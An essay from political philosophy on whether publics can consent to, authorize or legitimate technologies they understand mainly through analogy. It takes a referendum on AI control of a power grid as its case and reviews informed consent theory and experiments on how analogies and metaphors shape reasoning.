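# Democratic consent to technologies the public understands only by analogy

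## The question and the terms it needs

Democratic consent to technology is a problem in political philosophy and the study of risk. It concerns what could give anyone the right to build and run a system that a whole population depends on but most people cannot explain. People usually picture such systems through an analogy, which carries relations from a familiar thing (the source) to an unfamiliar one (the target). For example, they picture electric current in a wire as water in a pipe, and a nuclear state's protection of its allies as an umbrella. Artificial intelligence adds a further difficulty, because the engineers who build an AI often cannot explain why it produced a particular result.

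Suppose a regional government asks its voters whether the power company may let an AI run the power supply. The AI would forecast demand, decide which plants generate and how much, and reroute power when a line fails. The supply would then be an AI-run system, meaning a public service or infrastructure in which AI makes operating decisions that people do not review one by one. Such a system is too complicated to explain in a leaflet, so the leaflets for voters use comparisons.

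Engineers already use several analogies. Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes a set of AI agents as a "co-pilot" for the people who operate the grid. A sponsored industry article in the trade publication Utility Dive uses "autopilot". *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes the control room as the brain of the grid, while *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) describes the human operator that way. In the referendum, the AI would be the brain. A voter who reads "co-pilot" will assume there is also a captain at the controls. "Autopilot" suggests a captain who can look away for hours and still take back control. If the AI is the brain, it is hard to see who has authority over it. The same person could reasonably vote yes after reading one leaflet and no after reading another, even though both describe the same machine.

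The proposal is plausible. In July 2026 a Chinese hydropower company launched an AI platform for a 10-gigawatt complex of hydro, wind and solar plants in Sichuan. According to Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026), the platform handles forecasting, dispatch, monitoring and market trading, and has cut the time needed to analyse river inflow and plan operations from an hour or two to about ten minutes. Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is paying for AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. The American laboratories have been careful to keep a person in charge. Choi and colleagues leave the final decision to a human operator because their software is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions. Giving the software the ability to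 act would be fairly easy, but making it accountable would be harder.

### Consent, acceptance, authorization, legitimacy

Consent is an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them. The legal scholar Kenneth Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, repeats Heidi Hurd's well-known line that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party". Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, gives the example of a traveller late for a flight who asks to borrow a car. Once the owner agrees, the traveller no longer has a duty to the owner to leave the car alone. Taking it may still be wrong overall, if the trip is trivial and the owner's family needs the car that week, because consent removes only one particular wrong.

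Philosophers disagree about what the act of consent involves. Some hold that the owner consents by waiving the claim in her own mind, others that she must also communicate this, or at least try to. On both views she has to do something, if only inwardly, and a resident who has never thought about the control room has not done even that. Officials who say that such residents agree are relying on presumed consent, which is consent that officials attribute to people they never asked.

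Renzo adds that full consent requires the party receiving it to be sensitive to whether it is there. Otherwise the consent is defective, and the recipient still owes something, such as an apology, compensation or an explanation. Renzo is writing about individuals, but by the same reasoning a ministry that would have built its power station whatever the neighbours thought seems to owe them something, even if they all happened to be in favour.

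Acceptance means that people put up with or use a technology, whether or not they have agreed to it. If the traveller takes the car without asking, and the owner later finds out and lets the matter drop, she has accepted what happened but did not permit it. Researchers define acceptance differently. *Public perception and acceptance of biotechnology in agriculture*, a study of opinion in Poland, adopts a definition of acceptance as a favourable response, which can include use. Taebi (2016), in *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, counts a technology as socially accepted even where a community merely tolerates it. This wider sense is more useful for infrastructure, since a household that pays its electricity bill every month has shown little more than tolerance.

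Taebi also retells a case from Louisiana, where a company asked communities to nominate sites for a "chemical facility", and apparently they did. The facility was a uranium enrichment plant. Enrichment plants are chemical plants, but they also carry radiological risks. The company did not tell the communities exactly what the plant was or give them any numerical estimate of the danger. It also consulted communities farther away but not those closest to the site. Some people accepted a "chemical facility", but it is doubtful that they consented to an enrichment plant, and the people with most at stake had no say.

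Authorization is a collective decision, made under rules that bind everyone, that gives someone the right to build or run a system. Say a town council votes seven to four to let a utility put a substation beside a school. A parent who spoke against it at the hearing has not consented, because consent is individual and a majority cannot give it for her. The utility is still authorized, and she now has a duty not to block its trucks. An entry on political authority in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several meanings of authority, including morally justified coercion, the capacity to impose duties on others, and a right to rule. The permit does not let the utility rule anybody, but the council that approved the substation can impose duties on people who opposed its decision.

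Legitimacy is the quality that gives a public decision a claim to acceptance from people who disagree with it. If the utility's engineers had written to warn of a fire risk, and the chairman had withheld their letter until the votes were counted, the council would still have authorized the substation by seven votes to four, and the utility could build it unless a court intervened. But the decision would lack legitimacy, or at least much of it, because the parent would have a good answer to anyone who told her that she lost and should live with it.

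Social scientists often use "legitimate" differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that Max Weber called a regime legitimate when the people under it believe in its authority. By that standard, a persuasive enough leaflet could make the AI's control of the power supply legitimate. The parent's complaint doesn't depend on what the town believes. Even if she is the only person who knows about the letter and everyone else is content with the vote, she is still right that something is missing from it. Legitimacy also differs from correctness. John Rawls allowed that institutions can be legitimate and unjust, and a council can make a poor decision that its opponents still ought to respect.

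Philosophers who share the parent's sense of the word disagree about where the claim on dissenters comes from, and their disagreement matters a lot when the public does not understand what it is voting on. John Locke held that nobody comes under another's political power without their own consent, express or tacit. (He did not think consent was enough, because a government that suspends natural law is illegitimate whatever people have agreed to.) Joseph Raz's test is whether people act better on the reasons they already have by following an authority's directives than by judging for themselves. An AI that kept hospitals supplied with power more reliably than any human operator might pass Raz's test even if nobody in the region could follow its reasoning. For Locke, it matters what the voters did when they said yes, and therefore what they thought they were agreeing to, so it is a problem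 if they understood the AI only as a "co-pilot".

### Why a public may not understand

People may not understand a system because someone keeps it secret, because understanding it takes training that few people have, or because its workings exceed what anyone can follow, even with training. Jenna Burrell drew this division for algorithms, but it applies to other technologies too. More than one of these reasons can apply at once. Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, point out that even experts struggle to understand the AI that governments use to award benefits or issue fines, because private firms supply the technology and the data come from many places.

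Disclosure can end secrecy without helping the public understand what is disclosed. Murray-Rust and colleagues borrow a distinction between nominal and effective transparency. An agency that releases documents its audience cannot use has achieved only nominal transparency. Publishing the complete rulebook of a power grid would end the secrecy, but the public still could not follow the rules.

Where the public doesn't understand a technology for lack of training, trained people do. North American transmission operators must pass a system operator exam, train at length on their own network and win certification from fellow operators. The reliability standard they work under runs to 1,926 pages, according to Choi and colleagues, and regional and company manuals bring the total to several thousand. No voter will read all that, but one operator can check another's decision, and an inquiry after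 a blackout can call both to give evidence. No single engineer understands the whole grid, but this matters little because the knowledge is spread over people who can each answer for a part.

When no person can follow a system's workings, the inquiry has nobody to call who can explain them. People can easily put a system in this class too quickly. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". The AI's reasoning may be beyond them, or they may keep poor records, which money and some discipline can fix. A February 2026 opinion post on the industry site Energy Central goes further, arguing that nobody can ever definitively audit a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots), and that AI agents should therefore never control the bulk power system.

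Nuclear deterrence is opaque mainly because governments keep their targeting plans and launch procedures secret. A patient reader can follow the basic theory of threat and retaliation. The electricity grid is opaque mainly because understanding it takes training, though some details are also kept secret for security. Genetically modified crops also mostly take training to understand. A plant biologist can explain what the inserted gene does, though companies guard some of their data. The long-run effects on a landscape may be uncertain to everyone, but that is uncertainty about the world rather than the design. Advanced AI has all three obstacles. Companies keep the details of their models secret, the mathematics takes years to learn, and even people who have learned it can describe how they trained a model but not why it gave one answer rather than another.

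### Why infrastructure is a special case

A person who distrusts a new phone can choose not to buy it. That decision does not harm the neighbours, and the model will be gone in a few years anyway. Buying a phone is not quite the same as consenting to everything inside it, but the buyer made a real choice.

Infrastructure offers very little of this. It reaches everyone. ERCOT manages power for more than 27 million Texas customers, according to its white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), which also lists uses of machine learning in its operations and planning. When a heat wave strained California's electricity supply in July 2021, the state's grid operator asked the general public to use less power between six and ten in the evening. A household with enough money can install solar panels and disconnect from the grid, but it will still depend on water pumps, traffic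 lights and a hospital that run on the common supply. The burdens also fall unevenly on the people who cannot leave. Taebi notes that a broad public may endorse wind parks that the communities next to them oppose, so a large majority in favor can include very few of the people who will live beside them.

Time also matters, because power plants and transmission lines stand for decades, and many of the people who will live with them are too young to vote or not yet born. Software is slow to change too. Choi and colleagues describe upgrading a control room's main systems as a complex job that can take years. These delays affect revocability, the public's practical ability to withdraw an authorization and live without the system. A law may let voters take the grid back from the AI at any election, but it will be of little use if the human operators have retired by then and nobody has trained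 their successors. A headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that a New York audit of the utilities' use of AI found risk in "growing dependency".

*The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis based on work with residents of Montréal, proposes that cities treat both streets and AI systems as things they must commission, evaluate and periodically commission again. Scheduled renewal would give people who had no vote the first time a chance to decide, provided the city can still realistically refuse when renewal is due.

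The question of consent without understanding has a historical part and a part about AI. The historical part is whether publics living under systems they understood mainly by analogy consented to them, merely accepted them, or authorized someone to act, and whether the result was in any way binding on those who objected. Most of the evidence comes from nuclear deterrence, the electrical grid and genetically modified crops.

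The other part of the question is whether AI-run systems differ from these in kind or only in degree. Someone who thinks they differ only in degree can say that the voter never understood the grid operator either, and that both systems are about equally opaque to her. Someone who thinks they differ in kind will reply that a person understood the grid operator's decision and could be questioned about it. With an AI-run system, there may be only another AI to explain what the first one did. That explanation would help only if it were faithful, meaning that it named what actually produced the behaviour and not merely something plausible, and if somebody could tell that it was faithful.

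## What informed consent requires, and why it fits a whole public badly

Medicine probably has the most developed rules about consent. A surgeon who removes a competent patient's appendix after she has refused commits an assault, even if the operation saves her life. A company may need a permit to build a chemical plant at the end of her street, but it doesn't need her consent, even though the plant could injure her too. In 1983 the engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as an experiment on society and argued that the people in the experiment should give informed consent, as the subjects of a drug trial do.

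### Five conditions and a phone mast

Informed consent is consent that a competent person gives voluntarily, after being told what matters to the choice and understanding it. The Encyclopedia.com article *Informed Consent* lists five elements: disclosure, understanding, competence, voluntariness and assent (an act of agreement). Phone masts are a fair test of all five, because the signal reaches everyone nearby, whether or not they own a phone. *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice* (Asveld, 2006) describes opposition to the antennas for 3G, a mobile network that let people watch video on their phones.

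Someone has to decide what to disclose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* sets out three legal standards. A doctor may have to tell patients what doctors in the field customarily tell them, what a reasonable patient would want to know, or what this particular patient would want to know given her own values. A phone company cannot meet the third standard with one leaflet for a whole town, and it would struggle to meet the second. Opponents of 3G cited many scientific publications on harm from the antennas' radiation, while public advisory bodies called that evidence flawed. Asveld remarks that the two kinds of publication look very similar to an outsider.

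Some of the information people need to give informed consent to a new technology does not exist yet. That is one reason van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, thinks informed consent cannot govern technology. The reason seems weaker than he suggests, because bioethicists generally accept that people can consent to trials of drugs with unknown side effects, provided the effects are unknown only because the science is at an early stage. A company could likewise tell a town what is still unknown. He replies that medical researchers usually know at least which kinds of harm to look for.

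Understanding is hard to achieve even in a clinic. Millum and Bromwich, in *Informed Consent*, report that people in clinical trials often have a poor grasp of the expected risks, or of the fact that a treatment is experimental. On the standard view, their consent was not valid. Longer forms may not help, since one that covers every serious risk can be too long to take in. Some philosophers therefore require only that people had a fair chance to understand. Others hold that consent is still valid if the person knows that her understanding is poor and agrees anyway. On this last view, a voter who knows that "co-pilot" is a rough comparison and says yes anyway has knowingly taken a risk, while one who takes the word literally has not.

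Competence is less of an obstacle for a mast, because parents could decide for their children as they do about an operation. But nearly everyone a nuclear waste repository could harm does not exist yet, and has no parent or guardian to ask. *Experimenting with Nuclear Waste* (Taebi, van de Poel and Bergen, 2016) puts the timescale of possible effects at 10,000 to 1,000,000 years.

As for voluntariness, the phone company threatens nobody, so it does not coerce in the usual sense. But philosophers also debate whether a choice is voluntary when a person has no decent alternative. On one account, an offer leaves a person's choice voluntary as long as the offer itself does not unfairly take options away. Offering a sick person a drug with nasty side effects passes this test, because it gives her one more option. Putting up the mast may fail it, because the resident could once live in her own house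 without a mast nearby, and now she can avoid the mast only by moving at her own expense.

Usually nobody asks a resident whether she agrees to a mast, so she has given no consent to examine, and a majority vote would not supply it. She also has no individual right to withdraw from the arrangement, as a research subject does when she changes her mind and leaves a study.

### Ten people out of ten thousand

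Suppose a company wants to build a chemical plant in a town of 10,000 people and explains the plant so well that everyone understands it, which probably no company has ever done. All but ten people agree to it. If consent works here as it does in a hospital, the company cannot build. A patient who refuses an operation decides only what happens to her, and the person in the next bed can still have one. But a plant that might explode puts the whole town at risk, so the company cannot build it just for the people who agreed.

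Better persuasion would not help much. If each resident independently had a 99.9% chance of agreeing, the chance that all 10,000 would agree is about one in 22,000 (0.999 to the power of 10,000). For even odds of unanimity, the company would have to reduce each resident's chance of refusing to about one in 14,400. Real neighbours influence each other, so these odds are somewhat too low, but a country can have a thousand times as many people as this town, which makes unanimity harder to get. A resident who likes the plant might also refuse, hoping the company will pay her to agree.

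Refusal can also harm people. If the new plant would replace an older, dirtier one, the ten refusers keep everyone else breathing fumes they never agreed to either. A rule against imposing any risk without everyone's consent would forbid both plants.

Still, the ten may have a strong case if they all live along the fence and, like the neighbours of a wind park, carry most of the burden. In medicine, a refusal protects a person even when others would gain by overriding it. Researchers cannot enrol someone against her will, even if the drug might save thousands. Anyone who rejects an individual veto over technology also gives up that protection and needs to replace it.

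Medical ethics itself does not apply the patient's veto to whole populations. The philosopher Onora O'Neill points out in *Some limits of informed consent* that public health policies have to be uniform, so a government cannot adjust water purity or quarantine to each person's choice. Vaccination in Britain is a partial exception. Parents may refuse the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, and some did so while relying on other children's vaccinations to protect their own. That protection weakened as more parents refused.

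Martin and Schinzinger saw the problem and suggested proxy consent, in which a group agrees on behalf of many people with similar interests and similar exposure to the risk. Van de Poel asks whether the group must be unanimous. If so, a single member can again veto the decision. If a majority is enough, it is doubtful that the outvoted members, or the people they represent, have consented.

### Consent that nobody asked for

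Another way to keep the language of consent is to find agreement in what people already do. Tacit consent is real consent given by conduct instead of words, as when a patient sees the needle and holds out her arm. John Locke argued in the *Second Treatise of Government* that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey that government, even if they only lodge there for a week or travel on the highway.

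David Hume replied in "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on each day's wages is not free to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and would drown if he jumped off, and who therefore does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard. Staying is a sign of agreement only if leaving is a real option, which is the standard objection to tacit consent. O'Neill (2001), in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information*, adds that people may stay silent because they haven't noticed what is happening, or because they are cynical or afraid. If silence were enough, they would be consenting to everything they did not actively oppose.

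Tacit consent can work where everyone knows what silence means and objecting is easy and carries no penalty. A council could write to every household, telling them it will treat no reply by the end of the month as a yes. But then a single objection shows that not everyone in the town consents, and the veto problem returns.

Hypothetical consent is the agreement people would have given if asked under suitable conditions. Doctors rely on it when they operate on an unconscious accident victim. It is also a common basis for presumed consent, as when officials reason that residents would approve of a project if they understood it. The idea has roots in Kant, who linked respect for persons to treating them in ways they could rationally agree to.

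Ronald Dworkin made the now-standard objection to hypothetical consent, that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Suppose the owner of a painting, not knowing its value, would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday does not oblige him to sell at that price on Wednesday. If people would agree to a project, that may be evidence that it is good for them, but then its benefits justify it and the hypothetical consent adds nothing.

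The town also differs from the accident victim in that a ministry can ask the residents and has chosen not to, while the doctor cannot ask her patient. Somebody must then decide what the residents would think if they knew more, usually an expert who already favours the project. This comes close to what Robert Dahl called guardianship, which is rule by a qualified few on the ground that ordinary citizens are not competent to decide.

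### What a person gives up when she consents

Much of the trouble comes from requiring people to understand what they agree to, and O'Neill thinks many accounts of consent set the wrong requirement for understanding. People always consent to something under a description. At Alder Hey, a hospital in Liverpool, some parents agreed to let doctors remove tissue from their dead children, and later objected that they had not agreed to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, but O'Neill says the parents were right as a point of logic. A person who agrees to one thing does not thereby agree to what it entails or causes if she does not see the connection. The Louisiana communities that accepted a "chemical facility" could likewise object that they had not agreed to the uranium enrichment plant.

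More detail cannot fully solve this, because any description could include more. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, conclude that consent can never be fully specific. They explain it as a way of waiving particular obligations, prohibitions and rights. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* describes a perimeter of rights around each person, which she can relax for a particular purpose. A surgical patient gives up her expectation that nobody will cut her open, but only for one operation by a qualified surgeon, and she still expects that nobody will sell her appendix. She has to know what she is giving up, but not how the anaesthetic works.

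This account suits complicated technology fairly well. To consent to an AI that balances a power supply, a voter would need to know which of her expectations she was giving up, for example that a person decides which district loses power in an emergency. She would not need to understand how the AI does the balancing, and she could learn what she needs from an analogy that is wrong about the mechanism. The analogy of a "co-pilot" would fail if the human operators had no time to intervene, even if it were accurate in every other way. On this view, the fact that nobody can explain an AI would not be enough to show that nobody can consent to it.

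O'Neill wants patients to get a limited amount of accurate information, with easy ways to ask for more and to withdraw consent. Patients can then check that nobody is deceiving or coercing them, which she takes to be the point of consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this view. A doctor who explains a crucial risk clearly, then finds that her patient has misunderstood it, ought to try again, although she has deceived nobody. Likewise, a ministry ought to try again if a poll shows that most readers misunderstood its honest leaflet.

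The waiver account also leaves each person with a veto. O'Neill herself says that patients who can ask for more information and can withdraw consent have in effect a veto over what doctors do to them. If the account were applied to a whole public, each resident would have to waive her own expectations, and some would refuse.

### Treating technology as a social experiment

If a public cannot give informed consent, other arrangements might serve some of the same purposes. Asveld looks for them by comparing medicine with technology, leaving aside the number of people each affects. Medicine has one aim, health, which hardly anyone questions, so doctors seeking consent do not have to ask whether curing people is worthwhile. But people often disagree about the aim of a technology. The 3G protesters thought the existing antennas were good enough, and called the new ones "games-antennas for addicted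 consumers".

Risks are also better known in medicine than in engineering. Researchers test a drug under controlled conditions and doctors prescribe it for defined uses, so a patient hears a fairly settled estimate and only has to judge whether the risk is worth taking. Engineers have to guess how people will use a device and what might make it fail, so their estimates vary with their guesses. Asveld also calls medicine more "exclusive", because patients who go to a clinic have already accepted medicine's basic premises, whereas people who live near a mast may not have accepted any premises behind it.

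Asveld concludes that technology needs more debate than medicine, including debate about its purposes, but that the individual's say should be less decisive. She argues that lay people are the authorities on which risks they want to take but not on how large the risks are, and that these questions are hard to separate in technology. But if engineers' estimates rest partly on value judgements, engineers have no special authority over that part either. Her contrast between technology and medicine may also be too sharp, since she herself mentions vaccines as a medical case that causes fierce disputes.

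Van de Poel adopts the idea of technology as an experiment but drops individual consent. He calls a technology experimental while people have too little experience operating it to judge its benefits and risks. He starts from a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980, that people can change a technology while it is new, but by the time they know what it does to society, it is often too entrenched to change. Van de Poel proposes introducing a technology gradually, watching its effects, and staying able to adapt or stop it.

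He derives sixteen conditions from the codes for medical research, and four of them stand in for individual consent:

- The experimental subjects receive information.
- Democratically legitimized bodies approve the experiment.
- The subjects can influence how it is set up, carried out, monitored, evaluated, adapted and stopped.
- The subjects can withdraw.

Because a majority might still sacrifice a few people for the common good, he adds protection for the vulnerable, a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm. These conditions would have to protect the ten people who refused, as the veto did.

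For nuclear waste, Taebi and colleagues set three minimum conditions: information, approval by democratic bodies, and influence over setting up, carrying out and stopping the experiment. They do not include a right to withdraw. A person can withdraw from a repository only by moving away or getting it closed, and if any one person could get it closed, everyone would have a veto. Van de Poel can allow for this omission because he treats his own conditions as obligations that stronger reasons may override.

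Van de Poel calls approval by a democratic body a form of collective consent, though it is really authorization. Calling the introduction of a technology an "experiment" is itself an analogy with medical research, and it holds only in part. A drug trial has an experimenter, but van de Poel admits that a new technology often has no single one, so he also asks for a clear division of responsibilities. Researchers can usually halt a trial quickly, but Taebi, Roeser and van de Poel (2012), in *The ethics of nuclear power*, concede that completely stopping waste disposal may be impossible, and recommend keeping other methods of storage open. The need to keep checking still applies. Taebi and colleagues argue that society should continuously address whether nuclear energy is morally acceptable, because one approval at the start cannot take account of what people learn later.

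### Whether legitimacy requires public participation

Elections do not normally give people influence over how a technology is set up and run. Many scholars and officials, especially in Europe, think that controversial science needs special forums where lay people and scientists debate as equals, and that governments should give real weight to the results. They argue that decisions made without such forums lack legitimacy. Some philosophers, using genetically modified crops as their test case, reply that the leading theories of legitimacy do not require these forums.

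Several of these theories count a policy as legitimate if everyone it affects could reasonably accept it. "Could reasonably accept" might mean "would accept if fully rational and informed". A mistaken fear about the crops then does not count, and the forum mainly serves to correct it. But supporters of participation wanted to get away from the idea that the public only needs educating. John Rawls looks instead for reasons that all reasonable citizens can share. The belief that modified crops are wrong because they are unnatural is not such a reason, so on his view a forum should not give it weight.

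Gerald Gaus and Kevin Vallier are more generous to objectors, letting citizens reject a coercive law for their own reasons, including religious ones. But a law that merely permits modified crops may not coerce anybody, and a forum cannot settle whether it does. In other theories, legitimacy depends on fair procedures, which free elections with open debate may provide. Few people demand a special forum for taxes or schools, and a small unelected group may represent the public badly. A forum could still repair a flawed debate, but the philosophers who make this argument deny that the European debate on modified crops was flawed in the relevant way, because the sceptics had ample opportunity to speak and failed to convince everyone.

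A defender of participation can grant some of this. The argument is only about legitimacy, and forums have other uses, such as finding harms that experts have missed. She might also follow Streiffer and Hedemann, who argued in 2005 that governments cannot just dismiss objections to genetic modification as such, because these objections belong to some reasonable outlooks. They favoured allowing modified food with mandatory labels. Their critics answer that Rawls's test excludes both the objection and the claim that it is mistaken, so neither can justify a law, and this seems right as a reading of Rawls.

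A citizen can object to the appeal to what informed people would accept. If estimates of risk depend partly on value judgements, as Asveld holds, nobody can give citizens the facts first and ask for their values afterwards, because someone has to choose the assumptions behind the estimates. If only experts choose them, a citizen who would have chosen differently has a complaint about the procedure, even if she is well informed. Giving her a chance to speak does not answer that complaint, because people can speak freely without having any influence.

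The comparison with taxes and schools also leaves out Collingridge's dilemma. A new parliament can change a tax rate in its first budget, but by the time voters see what a technology has done, they may no longer be able to remove it. A defender could therefore argue that a forum is needed only for technologies that are hard to reverse, rather than for all controversial science, because people need a say in those technologies before construction starts. Her opponents can answer that parliaments can also debate a technology before anyone builds it. The disagreement would then be largely about whether parliaments actually do this.

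## What people learn from an analogy, and what they get wrong

On O'Neill's account of consent, a voter could learn what she needs to know from an analogy even if it were wrong about how the technology works. But she still has to draw the right conclusions from it, and her conclusions depend on what she already knows about the familiar thing the technology is compared to.

### Relations carry over and surface features do not

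The psychologist Dedre Gentner calls her theory of analogy structure mapping. *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) illustrates it with the old comparison between a hydrogen atom and the solar system. Listeners first match the objects, pairing the nucleus with the sun and the electron with a planet. Then they carry over the relations between the objects, inferring that the electron revolves around the nucleus because the planet revolves around the sun. (Physicists no longer think electrons orbit like this, but the example still shows how the comparison works.) They don't carry over attributes, which are properties an object has on its own, so the analogy doesn't imply that the nucleus is yellow and hot.

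Listeners don't carry over every relation either. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but they tend to carry over only the difference in mass, because mass helps explain which body orbits which and heat doesn't. Gentner and Gentner call this preference for interconnected relations systematicity. Listeners also don't carry over absolute quantities. They infer that the nucleus is heavier than the electron, but not that it weighs 10<sup>30</sup> kilograms, as the sun roughly does.

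A listener can apply to the new thing only what she believes about the familiar one. If she thinks the sun goes around the earth, comparing an atom to the solar system will give her the wrong picture of the atom.

The usual analogy for an electric circuit is plumbing. The wire is a pipe, the battery is a pump or a raised reservoir, and a resistor is a narrow stretch of pipe. Water pressure corresponds to voltage, and the rate of flow to current. More pressure gives more flow and a narrower pipe gives less, which matches Ohm's law, that current equals voltage divided by resistance (I = V/R). People also compare electricity to a moving crowd, such as cars on a highway that loses a lane. Voltage is then how hard the crowd pushes, and a resistor is a gate it has to squeeze through.

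People might use these analogies only as ways of talking. To find out whether people also reason with them, Gentner and Gentner looked for problems on which the two analogies would lead to different mistakes.

### Two batteries and two resistors

Suppose a 6-volt battery drives current through a 3-ohm resistor. By Ohm's law, the current is 2 amperes. A second, identical battery or resistor can go in series (on the same path) or in parallel (on a separate branch), which gives four possible circuits.

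| Circuit | Total current | Plumbing picture | Crowd picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two batteries in series | 4 amperes (12 ÷ 3) | A reservoir on top of another doubles the height, so more flows | Hard to picture |
| Two batteries in parallel | 2 amperes (6 ÷ 3) | Reservoirs side by side are no higher than one, so the flow stays the same | Hard to picture |
| Two resistors in series | 1 ampere (6 ÷ 6) | Two obstacles, so less flows | Two gates in a row, so fewer get through |
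| Two resistors in parallel | 4 amperes (2 through each) | Two obstacles, so less flows (wrong) | Two gates side by side, so twice as many get through |

Beginners usually start with the rule that more batteries mean more current and more resistors mean less. This works for parts in series but not in parallel. The plumbing picture can correct the rule for batteries, and the crowd picture can correct it for resistors. More water would flow through two narrow pipes side by side than through one, but people who think of a narrow pipe as an obstacle tend not to see this. One person made this mistake in an interview. When the experimenter suggested picturing a crowd instead, the person imagined people milling about in an arena with two gates and got the right answer.

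In their first experiment, Gentner and Gentner tested 36 high school and college students who knew little physical science. The students compared each of the four circuits with the simple one, then reported whether they had thought of a flowing fluid, moving objects or something else. The analysis covered only students who had used the same picture on all four problems, and it excluded water users who gave wrong answers about real reservoirs. This left seven water users and eight crowd users. As Gentner and Gentner had predicted, the water users did better on batteries than on resistors, and the crowd users did better on resistors.

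This evidence is thin. More than half the students dropped out of the comparison, and those who remained had chosen their own analogies, so the students who thought of crowds may have differed from the others in other ways too. Gentner and Gentner also slightly overstate their main statistical result. They report F(1,13) = 4.53 as significant at the 5% level, but the cut-off for a sample of this size is 4.67, and the p-value is about 0.053.

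In another experiment, they taught each of 18 students one of the pictures. Seven learned a crowd model in which mice run through gates while a loudspeaker shouts encouragement. Six learned a water model with a pump as the battery, and five learned one with a reservoir. On current through parallel resistors, the mouse group gave 93% acceptable answers, against 63% for the two water groups together, but "acceptable" included the wrong answer that the current stays the same. A stricter task counted only answers that the current goes up. The mouse group scored 71%, the pump group 50% and the reservoir group 40%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The 93% and 63% also fit 13 answers out of 14 and 14 out of 22, which would mean that each person answered twice and the significance test treated 36 answers as if they came from 36 people.

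Gentner and Gentner also wrongly predicted that the reservoir group would do best on parallel batteries. On voltage, the reservoir group got 40% right, the mouse group 64% and the pump group 33%, with no significant differences. The researchers had also tested the students on how actual water or mice would flow in such arrangements, and the groups averaged between 32% and 42%. Later interviews suggested that even college-educated people often think water starts out strong at the reservoir and weakens along the pipe. They also treat pressure, speed and amount as a single "strength". They made the same mistakes about electricity, so the analogy had apparently worked but had carried over false beliefs about water. Misunderstanding the source does not explain everything, because the mouse group understood its source no better and still scored 86% on parallel batteries in the stricter task.

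Groups of five to eight people are too small to show how much a picture usually matters, but the failed prediction is still a useful warning for anyone writing a leaflet. On most airliners, the captain and co-pilot take turns flying. A voter who knows this could conclude from the word "co-pilot" that the AI will sometimes be in control, while one who thinks a co-pilot only assists will conclude that it won't be.

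### Whether a metaphor changes a political judgment

Policy questions, unlike circuit problems, often have no correct answer, so researchers on political metaphor usually measure whether a metaphor shifts opinion. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) review the best-known experiments, their own studies from 2008 to 2011, in which people read a short report about rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. The report described crime to some readers as a "beast" ravaging the city and to others as a "virus". Those who read "beast" were more likely to favour enforcement, such as more police patrols or longer prison sentences, while those who read "virus" leaned more towards social reform, such as better schools and more jobs. Most people did not remember the metaphor afterwards, and the effect disappeared when the metaphor came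 at the end of the report instead of the beginning.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, noticed that nobody had compared the two metaphors with a literal version, or measured what people thought before reading. The rest of the crime report also contained many phrases, such as "defense systems have weakened", that could support either metaphor. In four experiments, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people, they gave some readers a version that called crime a "problem" and some a text without the supporting phrases. The choice of metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the experiments, including the largest, which they had designed to detect a small effect. In the two experiments that measured opinion beforehand, reading about crime moved people towards enforcement whichever version they read.

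Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied that the public had changed its mind about one of the five policies. In 2011 people rated neighbourhood watch programmes as leaning towards enforcement (59 on a scale from 0 to 100), but in 2014 a new sample rated them as leaning towards reform (37). Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified this policy and combined Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own. Enforcement was then the first choice of 34.0% of "beast" readers and 29.6% of "virus" readers. Under the old classification, the same data showed a larger share of "virus" readers choosing enforcement. The new ratings give a reason for the change, but the result is fragile because its direction depends on how one ambiguous option out of five is classified.

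The better evidence is an experiment that left out neighbourhood watch and asked 521 people to choose between more patrols and better education. Among those who read crime described as a "beast", 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% of those who read "virus". The gap between the parties was almost three times as large, with 70.7% of Republicans and 48.8% of Democrats choosing patrols.

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. On average, metaphorical messages were more persuasive than literal ones by 0.11 standard deviations, so a typical reader of the metaphorical version was more persuaded than about 54% of those who read the literal one. The effect was larger on beliefs (0.29) than on attitudes (0.10), and not significant on what people intended to do. The average excludes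 the original beast and virus experiments, because they had no literal version, but includes Steen and colleagues' four experiments. Studies in journals found somewhat larger effects than theses and conference papers, so the true average may be a little lower. A separate meta-analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015, on various topics, also found a small effect, a correlation of 0.09 between metaphor and persuasion.

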